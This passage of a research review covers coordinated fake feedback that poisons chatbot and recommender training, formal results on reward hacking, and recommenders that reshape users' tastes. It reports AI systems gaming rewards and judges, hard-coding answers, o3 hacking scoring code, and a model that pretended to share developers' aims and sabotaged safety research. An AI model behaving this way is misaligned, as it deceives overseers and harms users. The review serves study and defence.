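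In multiple-choice tests, one model's rate of choosing a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the problem. In a similar test with false financial news, the number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings concern other topics and don't counteract them. If so, having more honest users may offer less protection than companies expect.

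The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. It mostly returned to what it had said before training, and even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, it produced the false content only 16% of the time. Insecure coding habits, however, carried over to open-ended tasks. The researchers describe the results of a second training method as comparable, but the false claims appeared much less often with it.

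These results come from a simulation on models far smaller than leading commercial chatbots, whose developers may filter ratings before using them. They are a good reason to test such filters, but they don't show how easily a user could change any particular product. The simulated user submitted hundreds of ratings, so limiting each account's influence would make the attack harder.

### Detecting coordinated feedback

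An operator can look for feedback that is too unusual to be genuine. Headline C had a click rate of 1%, so 600 new visitors should have produced about 6 clicks, but the automated visitors produced 600. Fraudsters can hide better by adding visits without clicks, though this makes each fake click more expensive.

Anomaly tests become less reliable when fakes are rare. Suppose a site has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and a test catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of honest accounts. The test flags 900 fakes and 9,990 honest users, so about 92% of the accounts it flags are honest.

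The mistakes may also fall mainly on unusual users. If the error rate is 0.5% for most people but 10.5% for a minority who make up 5% of honest users, the average is still 1%. The test would look accurate to the operator, even though the feedback of more than one in ten people in the minority no longer counted.

Account clustering looks for groups of accounts that seem ordinary individually but behave too similarly. Two accounts that each rate 20 items at random from a list of 10,000 will share 0.04 items on average. If fifty accounts all share fifteen items, they are almost certainly connected, but they might belong to fans of the same singer, or to people with a rare illness who all marked down the same wrong medical answer. Shared devices and network addresses provide more evidence, though people at the same school or library can share them too.

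An operator that isn't sure whether a cluster of accounts is honest can reduce the cluster's influence instead of deleting its feedback. For example, it could count a cluster of n accounts as √n people. The 600 automated visitors would then count as about 24, and headline C's click rate would rise from 1% to 1.2% instead of 6.6%. But an honest community of 600 people would lose just as much influence.

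*Trust weighting* gives more weight to accounts with a good record. A simple version measures how often each account has agreed with the majority and sets

weight = 2 × agreement rate − 1

so that someone who agrees only half the time counts for nothing. Suppose 9,500 sighted users of a chatbot agree with the majority 80% of the time, and 500 blind users, who need answers in a different format, agree 55% of the time. Their weights are 0.6 and 0.1. The blind users make up 5% of the raters but have only 0.9% of the total weight. As the chatbot learns to ignore their needs, they may disagree with the majority more often and lose still more weight. A patient fraudster, meanwhile, can earn a high weight by agreeing with the majority on things that don't matter.

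Operators can judge accounts more fairly by using items whose correct rating they already know, such as answers that experts have checked. This works for factual accuracy but not for matters of taste. Operators can also measure errors separately for each language or user group, and let people appeal.

Another defence is for the operator to choose who gives feedback. If 1,000 of a site's million accounts are fake and the operator invites 10,000 accounts at random to rate something, only about 10 of the invitations will go to fakes. Their owner can't increase that number by voting more often, only by creating more accounts. But the operator gets less feedback, and the sample may include too few members of small minorities to measure their views accurately, unless the operator deliberately invites more of them.

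Detecting a cluster also takes time, because it becomes easier to see as its accounts do more, but a system like MSN's releases an updated model every five minutes. Even if the operator later deletes the fake clicks on headline C and retrains, it can't recover the clicks that other headlines would have received in C's place.

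## Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning research, since 2016

A learner can exploit a faulty reward even when nobody is faking clicks. Much of the research on this comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more. A bandit is the simplest case. In the general case, each action also changes the situation the learner faces next, so the learner may have to give up some reward now to earn more later.

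*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, presented reward hacking as one of five practical research problems. Its running example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and can therefore do well by switching off its camera. In another example, a system shows popular ads in larger type, so an ad that briefly does well by chance gets more clicks because of its size and can stay in the top position permanently. In the same year, OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. Such examples showed that reward hacking happens but did not show how to predict when it will.

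### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare policies by their expected total reward, J. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it never lowers the true reward.

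Suppose a site has three headlines, and clicks rank them in the same order as reader satisfaction does:

| Per 1,000 impressions | Clicks | Satisfied readers |
|---|---|---|
| Headline X | 100 | 50 |
| Headline Y | 60 | 40 |
| Headline Z | 50 | 10 |
| X half the time and Z half the time | 75 | 30 |

Switching from Y to an even mix of X and Z raises clicks from 60 to 75 but lowers the number of satisfied readers from 40 to 30. Clicks are therefore hackable, even though they rank every headline correctly. To rule this out, the number of satisfied readers would have to rise linearly with clicks. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the true reward is not constant and the learner can use any policy, including policies that choose at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This also holds when only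 policies that score close to the maximum are considered.

The result is less severe when the learner has a finite list of policies, for example because it never randomises. In the paper's example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe. One that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Roughly, the total value of what a proxy leaves out must not exceed the value of any single thing it counts. Clicks leave out accuracy, regret and returned purchases, so they are unlikely to meet this condition.

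The definition is stricter than most operators need. In the table, a learner that maximised clicks would settle on X, which also satisfies the most readers. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before releasing it. MSN's news system released a new model every five minutes, which left little time for such validation.

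### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system that must divide limited resources between several things people value, but whose proxy covers only some of them. In one example, a content recommender's total value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four numbers can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy because they are hard to measure.

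The table follows one possible path, from invented starting values:

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is worthwhile, because revenue is low and easy to raise. Beyond the halfway point, each gain in the proxy causes a loss larger than its benefit. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers the total by almost 2.

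Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system optimizing an incomplete proxy converges, it drives every quantity the proxy omits to its lowest possible value. The harm depends on how low that value is. If trades bring diminishing returns, as they do in this model, and an omitted quantity can fall far enough, total value eventually drops below any given level. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and finds conditions under which a proxy that includes everything people value can still lead to the worst outcome.

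The designers can do better by updating the proxy while the system runs. At each stage they would reward whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses, which in the table means revenue and engagement quality up to the halfway point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that value then rises, as long as the system wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the designers' updates. YouTube's moves from clicks to watch time and then to viewers' ratings look like a slow version of this. But the method requires the designers to know how much value a little more well-being would add at each moment, and they left well-being out of the proxy because it was so hard to measure.

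Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a further problem with learning rewards from people's choices. People often choose things they don't enjoy in order to get something they want, and the usual methods of learning a reward treat the unpleasant step as rewarding in itself. Their example is abstract, but a job site can illustrate the idea. Suppose a week of searching is worth −1 to a user, a job is worth 100, and someone who finds a job doesn't search again for about a hundred weeks. Because people keep choosing to search, the learned reward gives each week of searching +5. Finding the user a job then yields a learned reward of about 105 over a hundred weeks, or roughly 1 a week, while keeping them searching yields 5 a week, so a system that plans ahead will keep them searching. Marklund and colleagues prove a result this extreme only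 for their own small example, though they expect the problem to be wider.

### More capable learners can do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied misspecified rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. They built nine faulty rewards of three kinds, each of which has a counterpart in systems trained on clicks. In *misweighting*, the reward covers the right things in the wrong proportions, as when a feed gives a share far more weight than a hidden post. In an *ontological* fault, the reward uses the wrong quantity for a concept, such as clicks for satisfaction. In a *scope* fault, the reward measures the right quantity in too few places or for too short a time, as when a test lasts only two weeks.

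In one traffic simulation, the goal was to reduce average journey time, but the reward was average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto a motorway. Larger ones stopped cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because some cars never got onto the motorway.

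In five of the nine cases, more capable learners earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. The fifth case is debatable. The learner reduced a diabetic patient's health risk by giving more insulin, which counted as a failure because the researchers had defined the true reward as the cost to a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment.

Hacking also occurred where the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across runs of the same policy. The correlation was usually lower after training than near the start. It was still somewhat informative, since the most strongly correlated pairs showed no hacking and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most. For a click-trained system, a correlation measured on last year's pages is weaker evidence about a model trained to raise clicks since then than about last year's ranking model.

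Later work suggests that sudden failure is less typical than those four cases imply. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) found that hacking emerged gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Pan and colleagues saw jumps mainly as they increased network size, whereas Shihab and colleagues followed learners through training.

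### The curve of true reward

A *reward model* is trained to predict feedback, and its predictions then serve as the reward for training another model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimising a language model increasingly hard against such predictions. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one.

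They measured optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its original behaviour, π₀. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) × log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. KL is zero if nothing has changed, and grows as the new policy favours outputs that were once rare. With d = √KL, they found that two simple curves fitted the true reward R well, measured as the gain over the original model. For *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score,

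R = d × (α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d × (α − β log d)

Here α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. The best-of-n curve has derivative α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning curve has derivative α − β log d − β, so it peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL of 4. Choosing the best of n answers produces a KL of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues used this bound as their measure of distance, and it reaches 4 when n is about 147.

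| Answers to choose from | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 3.24 | 0.61 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. Between 147 and 100,000 answers, the score the system maximises keeps rising while the true reward falls by almost 40%. If reinforcement learning had an α of 1 and a β of 0.5, the true reward would peak at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of about 7.4.

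Larger reward models performed better. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount, which differs from the pattern in Pan and colleagues' simulations.

Wahi summarises work from 2025 on choosing among generated answers, which found that true reward does not always rise and then fall. It can also improve steadily, stay flat, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. In a production case that Wahi reports, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

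The number of options a bandit has limits how far it can move along such a curve. If it starts by showing thirty articles equally often and ends by showing only one, its KL divergence from the starting policy is log 30, or 3.4, which is below the peak in the table. With two headlines, the limit is 0.7. A system that writes its own headlines has far more room to overoptimise.

One response is to stop training near peak quality. *EvalStop* proposes that a training platform end a job once an independent quality score has fallen several times in a row, and keep the best version so far. The paper tests this in simulation. An online learning system can't simply stop training, because its model would soon go out of date.

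### A definition based on correlation

The other common response is a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey, give the usual objective as

expected reward − τ × KL

where τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments this worked much like stopping early, and gave no better true reward at a given distance.

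*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, proposes a different penalty, based on a less demanding definition of reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the situations and actions produced by a *reference policy*, such as the one already in use. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy earned. The definition excludes rewards that were never sensible, and it doesn't count a policy as hacking just because it falls short of the best possible one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to prove, under its own assumptions, that a reward corrected with human feedback is not hackable.

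Suppose a site's editors use three kinds of headline:

| | Share of showings | Clicks per 100 showings | Satisfied readers per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 45% | 6 | 5 |
| Dull | 45% | 2 | 1 |
| Overselling | 10% | 8 | 1 |

When the editors choose the headlines, clicks and satisfaction have a correlation of 0.64, and 2.8 readers per 100 showings are satisfied. A learner that maximises clicks will show only overselling headlines, which satisfy 1 reader per 100 showings, so it is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

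Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which for a bandit is

χ² = Σ p² / q − 1

where q is each option's share of showings under the reference policy and p its share under the new one. Showing only overselling headlines gives a χ² of 9, because the editors seldom used them, while showing only good ones gives 1.2. The learner then maximises

average proxy reward − σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. The better the correlation, the weaker the penalty. If a policy scores higher on this measure than the reference policy does, its true reward must also be higher.

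In the example, the best policy by this measure shows good headlines about 73% of the time and overselling ones about 27%. It satisfies 3.9 readers per 100, up from 2.8. Showing only good headlines would satisfy 5, but the learner found its policy without seeing how satisfied readers were with each headline. It needed only the overall correlation, which an operator could estimate from a survey.

The guarantee depends on keeping the same reference policy. The first round of training removes the dull headlines, which had made clicks look like a good proxy. If the site then adopts the new policy as its reference for the next update, the correlation between clicks and satisfaction goes from 0.64 to −1, because the remaining headlines with more clicks satisfy fewer readers. A system that measures each update against the previous version could therefore move in small steps towards a page full of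 overselling headlines.

### Detectors and their error rates

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect hacking without access to the true reward. Their detectors compare a new policy with a trusted one that people have checked, and raise an alarm if the two choose very different actions in the same situations. The researchers measured how often each detector gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

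The detectors' results were uneven. In the epidemic simulation, a detector based on the average difference between policies succeeded 45% of the time, while one based on the range of differences succeeded 88% of the time. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. The tests were small, with 10 to 23 policies each. On one traffic task, where 7 of the 10 policies were bad, the best detector's F-1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.824, the same score it would have earned by flagging all ten policies.

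A news site could use its editors' ordering as the trusted policy and compare how often each version shows each article. But the distance between two policies doesn't indicate whether a change is good or bad. If the trusted policy shows an honest headline and an overselling one equally often, showing either one 95% of the time is the same distance from it.

Shihab and colleagues combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 training episodes that experts had labelled, 21.3% of which contained reward hacking. The combined system caught 81.7% of the hacking (its recall), and 78.4% of its alarms were correct (its precision). In 1,000 such episodes, it would catch 174 of 213 cases, miss 39 and raise 48 false alarms. If hacking were rare, at 10 cases per 1,000 episodes, about seven in eight alarms would be false.

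The two most useful of the six detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, which a simulation can calculate at any moment but a search engine or feed seldom can. The paper includes a simulated recommender that trades clicks against satisfaction, but each simulated user's satisfaction was also available to the program.

A later version of the paper reports the same precision and recall for a different method, an *evaluator stress test*. The test changes features of an output that shouldn't affect its quality, such as formatting, and checks whether the score changes. It would suit a model that predicts whether people will like an article, since an engineer could add capital letters to the headline and check whether the prediction changes. But it is unclear how the same figures can describe two methods, so the figures are weak evidence for either.

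Reward hacking is easier to detect when it leaves visible traces. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding models problems they could pass by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and hidden extra tests added very little. Clickbait is harder to judge this way because the line between a lively headline and a misleading one is often unclear.

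### How common it is in current models

The rate of reward hacking depends heavily on the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had hacked its reward in about 30% of attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. This may be because the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks. Several generations of models have followed o3, so its figures can't be taken as the rate for models in late 2026. Shihab and colleagues' 21.3% comes from games, simulated robots and environments built to invite hacking, so it doesn't describe commercial chatbots.

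Subtler forms of reward hacking may be more widespread. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts wordiness, flattery and made-up reasoning as reward hacking when a model produces them because they raise its score. It describes exploiting surface features, such as wordiness and flattery, as the most common form. This form is difficult to count because no test file shows that it has happened.

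Learning to hack rewards can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by pretending to share its developers' aims and sabotaging code for safety research. Telling the model during training that the tricks were acceptable greatly reduced this other misbehaviour. Anthropic chose tasks that it knew were vulnerable, so the study shows that this can happen in realistic training but not how often it does. Wang and colleagues cite further evidence that learned shortcuts carry over to other tasks and can survive later safety training.

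A program that only ranks articles has no other tasks for such a habit to spread to. The finding matters more for chatbots and coding models that learn from users, because they use one set of skills for many tasks.

### What carries over to click-trained systems

Liu and colleagues note that many methods for training language models on human feedback treat the task as a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context and the answer is the option. MSN's choice of a top story has the same form. Skalse and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to clicks as much as to a reward model. So does the argument that a system will sacrifice what its proxy omits if doing so frees resources for what the proxy includes.

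Optimisation pressure carries over too, but with a simple bandit, outsiders can do the searching. A language model can search a vast range of possible answers by itself, whereas a simple bandit chooses from a short list. If a thousand publishers each try ten headlines and keep the one that gets the most clicks, most of the modest headlines disappear before the bandit receives its list. The limit of log 30 then understates how far the page has moved from what editors used to write.

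Drift away from tested behaviour is at least as serious in a system trained on clicks as in laboratory research. Laboratory researchers can compare every later version with a fixed reference policy, but an operator needs a holdout to do the same.

### What does not carry over

Researchers who run a simulation know the true reward because they wrote it, and they can restart the simulation to train many learners from the same point. The operator of a live system has only one population of users, who remember what they were shown before, and may never learn how satisfied most of them were. Live users can reveal a problem by complaining or leaving, which simulated users usually can't, but they often do so too late to show which update caused it.

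The formal results also assume that the true reward stays the same. On a news site, the true reward changes with events. An article about road closures may be the most useful one on the page during a storm and worthless two days later. This weakens any detector that compares a new policy with a trusted one, because a good policy on the day of a major event should look very different from last week's.

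The theorems of Skalse and colleagues and of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a fixed proxy. In a system trained on clicks, publishers and fraudsters can change how many clicks an option gets without changing its value to readers, so a proxy that was safe when the operator tested it can become hackable even if the learner stays the same. Fixing the reward may then achieve little until the operator also deals with the people exploiting it.

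A simple bandit has some protection because it scores each choice only by its immediate reward, so it can't trade a lower reward today for a higher one next month. If the job site in the earlier example used a bandit, it would compare a reward of 100 for a job offer with 5 for another week of searching, and show the offer. Only a system that counted the user's later visits would get more reward by holding the offer back, and such a system may also get more by changing what its users want.

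## Recommenders that change the people they learn from, since 2018

A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can score higher because its predictions get better or because its audience becomes easier to predict. Suppose a site has 1,000 readers. Half have regular habits, and the recommender predicts their behaviour correctly 90% of the time. The other half have varied tastes, and its accuracy for them is 60%. Overall accuracy is 75%. If 300 of the varied readers get bored and leave, overall accuracy rises to about 81%, although the recommender predicts each remaining reader no better than before.

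The readers who stay can change too, for example by developing a taste for whatever the site shows them most. Whether the recommender gains from this depends largely on how far into the future its reward extends.

### Short and long horizons

A hypothetical viewer visits a video site twice. On her first visit, she would watch a cooking video for 10 minutes or a heated political argument for 8, depending on which the site shows her. The cooking video would not change her tastes, but the argument would make her want more, and she would watch another one for 20 minutes on her second visit.

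| First video | First visit | Second visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Political row | 8 minutes | 20 minutes | 28 minutes |

A short-sighted learner, such as a simple bandit, compares 10 minutes with 8 and shows the cooking video. A learner that maximises viewing over both visits compares 20 with 28 and shows the row. It loses 2 minutes today, and gains 10 later only because the viewer's tastes have changed. Long-horizon systems often multiply later rewards by a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. Here, such a system shows the row if 8 + 20γ is greater than 10 + 10γ, which is true for any γ above 0.2.

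The short-sighted learner can still change her tastes by accident. It would also have shown the row if the row had held her for 11 minutes on the first visit. But it isn't rewarded for the change itself, so its training doesn't favor a video that changes tastes over an equally popular one that doesn't. The long-horizon learner isn't necessarily harmful, since it would also choose the 8-minute video if that were the first lesson of a language course she came to love.

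*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube system that picks candidates from millions of videos. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. YouTube added up the reward over 4 to 10 hours, so a video could be credited for a long evening of viewing but not for a habit that took a month to form. The live tests don't show the effect of this time window, because the old and new versions used the same reward. The largest gain, 0.85% more viewing time, came from a correction for showing several videos at once.

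Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, looked further ahead with a method called SlateQ. It replaces the immediate engagement from a clicked video with an estimate of its long-term value:

long-term value = engagement now + Σ P(clicks video i on the next page) × long-term value of video i

The sum covers the videos on the next page. Their long-term values include the pages after that, so earlier recommendations get credit for later viewing. In YouTube's version, a later visit counted for less the longer the gap since the previous visit.

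The researchers first tested SlateQ on simulated users whose interests could change. Of the 20 topics, 14 were low quality and 6 were high quality. Watching a video tended to increase a user's interest in its topic, and high-quality videos made sessions last longer, so a recommender could gain by steering users towards better topics. Average engagement per session was 159.2 with random recommendations, 166.3 with a short-sighted learner and 174.6 with the best long-horizon learner, which also recommended better videos. Steering benefited the simulated users because the researchers had made their satisfaction depend entirely on video quality.

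SlateQ then ran for three weeks on a small share of YouTube's traffic and produced consistently longer engagement than the short-sighted system. Ie and colleagues measured engagement, which can't show whether users' interests had changed or whether users welcomed the change.

Long horizons also make it harder to learn from an older recommender's logs. Inverse propensity scoring weights each recorded choice by the new system's probability of making it divided by the old system's, and these weights multiply over a sequence. If the new system is twice as likely to make each of ten choices, the sequence gets a weight of 1,024, and a few such sequences can dominate training. Chen and colleagues kept only the weight for the current choice and accepted a slight bias. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) continues work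 on the multi-step version.

### When a short-sighted learner isn't enough

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how keeping a learner short-sighted can fail as a safeguard. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. It includes changes in who uses the system, as when the varied readers left, and in what users like, as when the viewer acquired a taste for political rows. The researchers call an incentive to cause such changes *hidden* if the learner, even with ample capacity and training, behaves as though it were absent.

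They built a *unit test*, a tiny problem that checks for one fault. The learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each zero on average, and is scored on its squared error. Without exploiting a loophole, the best prediction for both is 0. The loophole is that predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other exactly 0 in the next round.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Honest predictions then have an average total squared error of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number and 0 for the second has an average squared error of about 1.25 on the first and none on the second. Its first prediction is worse, but its total error falls because it has made the second number predictable.

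Ordinary learners passed the test because they did not exploit the loophole. They adjusted to each round's error, and the benefit of a high prediction came one round too late to affect that adjustment.

Many failed when the researchers added an outer loop called population-based training. This runs several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner is still short-sighted, but if one happens to predict above 0.5, its later errors shrink, so the outer loop copies it. Larger populations and more frequent selection led to more failures.

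In a second test, one action earned more immediately, while the other, the patient action, earned more in the next round. Q-learning, a common algorithm, sometimes failed this test without any outer loop. The researchers had set its discount factor to zero, so it should have ignored future rewards, yet in three of five runs it kept choosing the patient action 80–90% of the time. Its consecutive actions tended to match, so its value estimates partly credited each patient action with the benefit of the one before.

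Companies also select among models in an outer loop. If engineers test ten short-sighted ranking models for two months and keep the one with the most viewing, a model that happened to form habits in users would have an advantage. A long holdout experiment can reveal that a model drives people away, but an operator that chooses models by long-run engagement also selects for those that change people in profitable ways.

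Krueger and colleagues then simulated a simple news site. Showing an article to one type of reader always increased that type's interest in the topic, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked the top article. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner and readers' interests moved faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader typically made up almost the whole audience. The researchers had built these shifts into the simulation, so the finding is that the outer loop increased them. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the outer loop increased the shifts only among those that were more than 60% accurate.

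Their proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner between copies of the environment, so a learner that makes one copy easier is moved before it can benefit. On a real site, this might mean moving groups of users to a different ranking model every day. Context swapping reduced failures in the unit tests to near the normal level, with some exceptions, but didn't work well on the simulated news site. It would also make long-run harm harder to trace, since no user would spend months with the same model.

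### Predicting the shift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that, since every recommender influences people's tastes, operators should estimate that influence before releasing one.

The method starts with logs of what people saw and chose. A neural network learns to estimate each person's current tastes from their past choices, using an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices. To test a new recommender, the program generates a page of its recommendations, predicts what the person would choose, adds that choice to their history and estimates their tastes again. Repeating this many times produces a forecast of how people's tastes and choices would change under the new recommender.

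The operator then compares the forecast with changes it considers safe. Carroll and colleagues use two standards: the tastes a person started with, and the tastes the person would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which they call *natural* shifts.

During training, the recommender is rewarded for how much a person would value each item by their current, original and natural tastes. Suppose the site has already given a viewer a taste for political arguments. Another argument is worth 9 by her current tastes, 1 by her original tastes and 2 by her natural ones, for a total of 12. A cooking video is worth 5, 5 and 4, for a total of 14. A recommender trained on engagement alone would show the argument, while one trained on the total would show the cooking video.

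The researchers tested this on simulated users who made more predictable choices if they had certain tastes, which gave a recommender a reason to push them in that direction. The table gives the total value of what users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories:

| | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
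| By original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty produced the most engagement, but users would have found its choices worthless by their original tastes. The short-sighted one pushed people in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalty kept the long-horizon recommender much closer to both standards, as expected, since it trained on them, but engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, though a company that depends on advertising revenue would probably disagree.

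Those recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real operator would have to train on a model of its users, so the researchers tested that too. The model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the unpenalised one's total score at 7.17, when it was actually 3.36. An operator could therefore use such a model to compare recommenders, but would be unwise to rely on its estimate of the harm.

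### Which changes are safe?

Both standards for a safe change have problems. If the standard is a person's original tastes, a music service is penalized for introducing someone to jazz. The "natural" shift under random recommendations allows for some change, but it reflects whatever creators have uploaded. If 70% of a site's videos are clickbait, the natural shift is how people would change when shown mostly clickbait. This shift is also hard to observe, and Chen and colleagues ruled out showing fully random videos on YouTube because this would probably have led to inappropriate recommendations.

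Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the changes a person would undergo if they could access and take in all content, but no experiment can measure those changes. They therefore treat a departure from the safe range as a reason to investigate, and accept that the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless or welcome changes.

Asking users doesn't fully settle whether a change in their tastes is good. The viewer who now enjoys political rows may approve of her new taste because she has it. Her views before the change may not be a reliable guide either, since she might have rejected the language course as well as the political rows.

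Krueger and colleagues point out that removing a system's reward for changing people differs from rewarding it for keeping them the same. If the system has neither reward, people can still change their minds after hearing a good argument. Carroll and colleagues' penalty goes further and discourages some of those changes. Discouraging change seems easier to justify for a sudden shift in political views across a whole population than for one person's interest in jazz.

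### How much weight the simulations can bear

The simplest objection to this research is that the simulated users changed because they were programmed to. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. In 2022 they wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

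A real recommender might also be unable to detect such an opportunity. Suppose people's monthly viewing has a standard deviation of 600 minutes, and one recommendation adds a single minute to it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a learner would need to compare about 5.7 million people who received the recommendation with as many who didn't. A small site would have too few users for this. YouTube has enough, with around a billion, but a learner that counts reward for only ten hours would still miss most of the effect.

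The simulations are therefore good evidence that certain training methods reward changing people, and very weak evidence about how much existing products do so.

### Narrowing without manipulation

A feed can become narrower even if nobody's tastes change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes shifts in users' preferences from bias in the recommender, which comes from unbalanced training data. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this bias with ten items that have fixed values of 1 to 10 points. An old system shows the worst item most often, 18% of the time, and the best item least often, 2% of the time. If a new system is trained on the old system's records without correcting for how often each item appeared, it shows the best and worst items equally often, about 5% of the time each. With the correction, it shows the best item almost always.

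On YouTube, the same correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently chosen videos. Viewing time didn't change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of greater enjoyment, though in 2012 YouTube had stopped treating extra views as a success.

Tastes can also drift without any learner trying to move them. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a model in which people move towards content they enjoy and away from content they dislike. Tastes and items are arrows of length 1, p and q, and a person's liking for an item is p · q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each item, the person's taste becomes

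p + η × (p · q) × q

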